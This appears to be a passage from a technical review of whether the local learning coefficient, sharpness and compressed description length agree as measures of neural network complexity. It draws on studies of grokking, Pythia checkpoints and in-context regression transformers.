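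### Sharpness as a rival explanation

Both results could also follow from curvature. The sharpness of a minimum usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, though some researchers use the trace. The learning rate limits this eigenvalue. If the loss is ½·h·w², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and leaves w farther from it. Training therefore can't settle where the sharpness is much above 2/η. In many networks, sharpness rises until it reaches this limit and then stays near it, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

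Lowering the learning rate raises the limit. Language models are trained with optimizers that rescale each weight's steps, which changes the limit, but *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) finds the same pattern for a correspondingly rescaled sharpness. This rescaled sharpness stays constant while the learning rate is constant and increases when the learning rate falls. With a cosine schedule, sharpness should therefore keep rising after warmup.

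Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the Hessian trace of their 160-million-weight model during training. It was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate decayed, much like the rounding error. They also found that a lower learning rate left the rounded weights closer to the original ones, but rounding still increased the loss more because the surrounding region of the loss landscape was sharper.

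In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), Rofin, Varre and Flammarion tested five larger language models. Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues takes too much computation at that scale, so they added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In the two models with a warmup–stable–decay schedule, this sensitivity was flat before the learning rate fell and rose sharply afterwards. They caution that the evidence linking learning-rate decay to sharpness is correlational.

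A rough calculation shows that the effect is large enough to matter for Pythia. If the learning rate falls to 38% of its peak, the limit 2/η rises by a factor of 2.65. If the whole Hessian grows in proportion, the number of levels increases by a factor of √2.65, or about 1.6, without any change in the LLC. The fit by Ouyang and colleagues implies an increase by a factor of 1.8 over the same steps. The two factors may be close by coincidence, since the calculation ignores Pythia's optimizer and the spread of its weights.

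The best evidence that sharpness affects how much performance a model loses to rounding comes from an intervention. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more, once with the standard optimizer and once with sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also have a low loss. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the sharpness-aware version lost 40% less of its benchmark performance than the standard version.

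The two versions had the same architecture and the same amount of training, so training time can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't rule out the LLC as an explanation, because a search for flat regions may also find regions that are more degenerate. Estimating the LLC of both versions would provide a comparison that the Pythia data can't.

Sharpness also depends on more than training time. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness starts high and falls steeply early in training. Later, it depends largely on the noise in the gradients, and smaller batches lead to flatter regions. In the check that Lau and colleagues ran on image networks, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered λ̂. Those changes also tend to reduce sharpness, so the check can't distinguish a response to complexity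 from a response to sharpness.

The absolute-noise results from the previous section are evidence against an explanation based on the Hessian trace alone. But the Pythia sampler rescales its steps for each weight, so λ̂ may still reflect curvature measured relative to that scaling.

### Separating sharpness from degeneracy

Sharpness is an alternative to the LLC as an explanation for the correlation, but not necessarily to description length, because a sharper minimum takes more bits to specify at any given tolerance. The Pythia networks may therefore have become harder to describe during training while λ stayed the same.

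The sampler settings offer a way to separate complexity from training time. For a quadratic loss, the formula given earlier makes λ̂ half the sum of h_i / (h_i + γ/(nβ)). This sum is known as the soft rank of the Hessian, and γ/(nβ) is its cutoff. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) argues that the soft rank, with the weight decay coefficient as its cutoff, is a measure of flatness that predicts generalization better than the trace does. As the cutoff approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which is the number of curved directions. Unlike the trace, the rank doesn't change when a network's weights are rescaled.

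Suppose a network has many directions with a curvature of 1, and training doubles each curvature to 2. The true LLC doesn't change, but λ̂ rises by 83% with the cutoff of 10 used for Pythia, and by only 0.5% with a cutoff of 0.01. If training instead doubled the number of curved directions, λ̂ would double at either cutoff.

Repeating the Pythia estimates at several lower cutoffs would show how much of the rise in λ̂ comes from sharpening. If λ̂ no longer rose during training at those cutoffs, the correlation with rounding would mostly reflect curvature, whereas a continued rise would probably mean that the number of directions that affect the loss was growing too. Lower cutoffs need longer chains because the sampler takes longer to explore shallow directions, and Urdshals and colleagues already had trouble getting stable estimates at the theoretically preferred temperature.

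Measuring the trace directly would also help. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this every 4,000 training steps with Hutchinson's method, which multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s without computing the full matrix. Researchers could take the same measurement on the Pythia checkpoints to check whether λ̂ predicts the critical number of levels better than the trace and the training step do.

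## Do the two measures agree on networks that fit equally well but work differently?

Two networks can fit the same training data equally well while using different algorithms, such as a memorized list and a general rule. Such pairs are a better test of whether the two measures agree than the Pythia checkpoints, because a difference in complexity can't come from one network fitting the data better. If the simpler network appears later in training, agreement also can't be explained by both measures rising during training, as λ̂ and the critical number of levels do on Pythia.

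As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated the LLC and measured a description length on the same pair of networks. The evidence comes from experiments on similar tasks that measured only one of the two. For example, the poisoned image network had a smaller local volume than the normal one, but Scherlis and Belrose did not estimate its LLC.

### Compressing networks that grok

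Most of these experiments study grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples. The usual task is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. For instance, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits describe the weights of small transformers during this process. Each network learned addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113. The training set contained 20% of the 12,769 possible equations for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. Storing the answers to 20% of the equations as an arbitrary list would take about 17,400 bits, at log₂ 113 bits per answer, whereas the rule fits in a short program. A network that replaces the list with the rule could therefore have a much shorter description.

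Their compression algorithm combines two of the methods from earlier sections, low-rank factorization and rounding:

1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a rounding step Δ.
2. Factorize each weight matrix, keeping the largest pieces until their singular values add up to a share τ of the total. If this would not save space, keep the original matrix.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
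4. If the loss has changed by less than the tolerance ε, compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and record the size.
5. Choose new values of τ and Δ on the basis of the results so far, and repeat. The smallest size is the estimate.

DeMoss and colleagues set ε to 1 nat. For a network with near-zero loss, this allows the geometric mean probability of the correct answer to fall to 37%, compared with 0.9% for a random guess.

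The method compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than bzip2 alone. This improvement was essential because the plain bzip2 sizes hardly changed during training. With the better method, the description length rose as the networks memorized the training data, then fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization (extra terms or noise that push training towards simpler weights) memorized the data but never generalized, and their descriptions stayed long.

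This last comparison is the most useful because the networks are at the same training step. For addition and multiplication, the regularized and unregularized networks both fitted the training data, so neither fit nor training time explains why one had a shorter description. The comparison is less controlled for subtraction and division, where the unregularized networks collapsed during memorization.

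The regularizer that DeMoss and colleagues designed favours their compressor. It adds noise to the weights during training, which makes the network less sensitive to rounding, and it penalizes matrices whose singular values are spread out, which makes low-rank factorization easier. The regularizer therefore causes some of the fall in description length, but probably not all of it, because networks trained with ordinary weight decay, which only shrinks the weights, also grokked, and on some tasks their description lengths rose and fell similarly.

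The low-rank step also mattered. With only rounding and bzip2, the descriptions were about twice as long, and the rise and fall disappeared for weight-decayed networks on addition and subtraction. On Pythia, rounding agreed best with λ̂. A compressor that ranks a language model's checkpoints well may therefore fail to distinguish a network that memorized a list from one that learned a rule.

### The description shortens after the network generalizes

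Later studies timed the compression more precisely. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), compression began after test accuracy started to rise in all 45 runs of one set and for 28 of 29 seeds in another. Forcing the weight matrices to be low-rank did not make networks grok sooner. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that rank fell about 20,000 training steps after accuracy jumped.

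A network can already be using the general rule while its weights still contain most of what it memorized. This timing fits an earlier account by Nanda and colleagues, which divides grokking into memorization, the formation of a circuit that computes the rule, and cleanup. A network just before the jump in accuracy and one just after it may have almost the same description length, even though they generalize very differently.

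Whether complexity rises or falls during training also depends on the measure. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) starts from the observation that randomly initialized weights have no structure and so cannot be compressed. By its measure, complexity falls as a network learns and rises when it begins to overfit. DeMoss and colleagues found that complexity rises at the start of training. One likely reason is that their method allows compression to change the loss within a set tolerance. An untrained network predicts no better than chance, so a compressor can discard nearly all of its weights without changing the loss much.

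### LLC estimates on modular arithmetic

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), a weekend hackathon project, gave the first LLC estimates for this kind of task. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons to add numbers modulo p. They also trained networks of the same design on random tables, which a network can only memorize because each pair of numbers has an arbitrary answer, the same in either order.

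For the networks that had learned to add, λ̂ grew linearly with p and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value for an idealized network. For the networks that had memorized random tables, it grew roughly as p², and for tables of up to 25 numbers it increased by about one for each memorized entry. Description length should show a similar contrast. A random table of 25 numbers has 325 distinct entries, so sending the 80% used for training takes about 1,200 bits, and the number of bits grows slightly faster than p².

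The comparison has two weaknesses. The memorizing networks learned random tables and the generalizing networks learned addition, so the result might reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the choice of algorithm. The sizes also barely overlapped, because Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted the estimates for the memorizing networks only up to size 25, near the smallest size of the generalizing networks. The memorizing networks did still have higher estimates at sizes up to 40.

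They also estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training, restricting the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, and concluded that the estimates tracked the change from memorization to generalization. A reader of the post was not convinced, because a falling training loss could also explain why λ̂ rose more steeply around the time of the change.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units were trained on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased, while training accuracy hardly changed. DeMoss and colleagues found a similar curve for description length.

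With cross-entropy, greater confidence alone could lower λ̂ even when the training loss looks the same. If a network raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.999, its loss falls by only 0.009 nats, but the curvature of the loss with respect to that answer's logit falls about tenfold. Their squared loss avoids this problem.

The experiment also helps to separate the LLC from sharpness. The trace of the Hessian followed λ̂ closely until the end of grokking, but after both accuracies had levelled off, the trace began to rise while λ̂ continued to fall. Cullen and colleagues did not compress these late networks. If average curvature determines how coarsely the weights can be rounded, the networks should become harder to round during this period, but if compressibility is linked to the LLC, they should become easier to compress.

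### Does theory give the generalizing network a lower coefficient?

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of both solutions and concluded that grokking moves a network from a higher coefficient to a lower one. The formulas don't establish this. For a hidden layer of K units, the memorizing solution has a coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, and a typical generalizing solution has K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the main experiment, the values are:

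| Solution | LLC from the formula |
|---|---|
| Memorizing | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing | 80,896 |

The generalizing solution has the higher value, which is only slightly below 81,408, half the number of weights. The formula removes only one redundant direction per hidden unit, so it treats the network as almost regular.

The comparison is also uneven, because the memorizing formula assumes a frozen first layer and counts only the second layer's weights. Allowing the first layer to vary could raise the memorizing network's coefficient. Cullen and colleagues note that a generalizing network may effectively use fewer than K distinct units, which would lower its coefficient. The network would have to use at most 343 units for its coefficient to fall below the top of the memorizing range, and at most 35 to fall below the bottom. But in their experiments the final λ̂ grew in proportion to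 the width of the hidden layer, so the number of units in use seems to grow with the network. Panickssery and Vaintrob found a much weaker dependence on size in their networks. For now, measurements support a lower LLC after grokking more strongly than theory does.

### A memorizing network with a lower estimate

Lakkapragada (2025) reports a contrary result in a footnote to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, where a memorizing network had a lower λ̂ than a generalizing model. The task was fitting a sine-like curve, not modular arithmetic. The memorizing network was a wide ReLU network, and the generalizing model was a linear regression on sine and cosine waves.

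Lakkapragada attributes the wide network's small coefficient to its many redundant weights. This is plausible, because a wide network can have many units that are inactive on the data and whose weights can vary freely. A linear regression with independent inputs is a regular model, so it has no redundancy to lower its coefficient.

The result is consistent with the link between the LLC and description length, because that link concerns codes based on a particular architecture. It also shows why a lower LLC can't be used to identify the general rule when the architectures differ. The evidence is weak, however, because Lakkapragada gives no numbers for this experiment and poor sampling could also have lowered the estimate for the wide network.

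The main grokking experiment in the same study used addition modulo 53. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each before and after to test whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The relationship was weak. Lakkapragada doesn't report in how many runs λ̂ fell, and defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one but assumes that it is negative, which would mean that free energy rises during grokking. These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether generalizing networks have a lower LLC.

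### Steering training between two algorithms

If the LLC affects which algorithm a network learns, then changing the LLC of one solution should change how often training finds it. *Patterning* tested this with transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The string "(())" is correctly nested, while "())(" is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data excluded all incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of each. A network could therefore reach zero loss either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets, and its answers on the excluded strings showed which method it had learned.

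The researchers estimated how much each training example would change the LLC of each solution. They found that strings that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets mainly raised the LLC of the nesting solution. They added more such strings to the data and confirmed on 15 existing networks that λ̂ rose substantially for those that checked nesting and hardly at all for those that counted. Then they trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

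| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

High accuracy means that the network checks nesting. After the first change, all 100 networks counted brackets instead, as the theory predicted.

The second change was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but λ̂ fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting. The relative change still favoured nesting, and more networks learned it. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method failed to predict how the estimates would move because the changes to the data were too large for its linear approximation.

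This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two training curves, because the researchers intervened and predicted the outcome. But adding examples also changes the gradients throughout training, so the LLC may not have caused the shift. The experiment also didn't measure compression. Counting seems to need a shorter program than checking the nesting, since a nesting check must also confirm that the running count never drops below zero. But nobody has measured whether networks that count need fewer bits for their weights.

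### In-context linear regression

Networks can also move in the opposite direction, from a general method to a memorized one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 input–output pairs (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). The outputs in each sequence were a linear function of the inputs plus noise, with the function drawn from a fixed set of M possibilities. The network had to infer the function from the earlier pairs. It could memorize the set and work out which function matched the examples, or use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for functions outside the set.

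With up to 128 functions, the fully trained networks behaved as if they had memorized those functions. With 362 or more, they used something close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 functions, the networks first approached ridge regression during training and later moved away from it.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and the LLC. The memorizing solution fits the training data better, but its LLC should grow with the number of functions, M. Networks should then use ridge regression early and memorize later, as with minimum A and minimum B. The estimates partly confirmed this. As M increased, λ̂ for the memorizing networks rose past the value for ridge regression at about the point where networks began to pass through ridge regression. Above 32 functions, however, λ̂ for the memorizing networks unexpectedly levelled off.

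Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same kind of transition using compressed size. They wrote computer code for an ideal memorizing method and an ideal general method, compressed the code and its data with several lossless compressors, and took the smallest size K as the complexity of each method. They then modelled a network's preference after N training steps as

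log odds of memorizing = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β),

where ΔL is the advantage of the memorizing method in loss, K_M and K_G are the two compressed sizes, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Early in training the second term dominates and favours the general method. As N grows, the first term takes over.

The model predicted the networks' outputs very well, with a mean R² of 0.97 for linear regression across different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. But compressed size alone didn't determine the preference. The fitted exponent β was smaller for wider networks, so the same number of bits led to a smaller penalty.

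In both accounts, memorizing becomes more complex as the number of functions grows, but the size of the increase may differ. Each function has eight coefficients, so a list at 32-bit precision takes 256 bits per function, or about 8,000 bits for 32 functions and 33,000 for 128. The coefficients are random, so a lossless compressor can't shorten the list much. Over the same range, λ̂ hardly rose. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the trained networks only partly implemented the memorizing method, so the weights might not contain the whole list. Compressing the weights would show whether they do, but neither group tried it. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the size of programs written by people, which may have little to do with how many bits a transformer's weights need.

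Memorizing gives a lower training loss for every finite M, so this is not a test at equal loss. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation also doesn't carry over to grokking. When two solutions have the same loss, the leading terms of the free energy favour the one with the lower LLC from the start, so they can't explain why a network would memorize first.

### How direct is the agreement?

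The table lists the main comparisons and whether anyone measured the other quantity on the same networks.

| Study and task | Complexity measure | Result | Other quantity on the same networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues, modular arithmetic | Compressed size of the weights | Rises with memorization, falls with generalization | No |
| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | λ̂ | Rises, then falls during generalization | No |
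| Panickssery and Vaintrob, addition and random tables | λ̂ | Higher for memorized tables | No |
| Lakkapragada, curve fitting | λ̂ | Lower for the memorizing network | No |
| *Patterning*, brackets | λ̂ | Training shifts towards the solution with the relatively lower λ̂ | No |
| Carroll and colleagues, in-context regression | λ̂ | Rises with the number of memorized functions, then levels off | No |
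| Wurgaft and colleagues, in-context regression | Compressed size of ideal programs | Larger for memorizing | No |

All the agreement is therefore indirect. The results in the first two rows match most closely, but they come from networks that differed in architecture, loss function, regularization and task size. Their curves agree on the order of events but not on how much complexity changes or exactly when.

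Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, report both kinds of measure but don't test whether they agree. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, reduced each weight to one of four values and estimated the complexity of the resulting patterns, which fell sharply as the network began to generalize. They calculated the learning coefficient only for a separate, much simpler model, using half its number of non-zero weights as a proxy. This proxy falls from about 4,700 for memorization to 49 for addition. They also set the simple model's description length proportional to its number of non-zero weights, so the two measures agree by definition.

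The two measures could also disagree on networks that use the same rule. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks to add, and these contained several independent circuits for the same sum. On the largest task, the number of circuits ranged from four to seven, yet λ̂ varied by only about 10%. Description length would presumably be greater with seven circuits than with four, unless the compressor could remove the spare ones without exceeding the loss tolerance.

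*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grok with networks that learn steadily, and finds that both learn the same features but encode them differently. When the researchers compressed the networks by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero, the steadily trained ones could be more compressible. In one setting, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%. Two networks can therefore differ in description length without having learned different algorithms. It remains unknown whether λ̂ would also differ between these networks.
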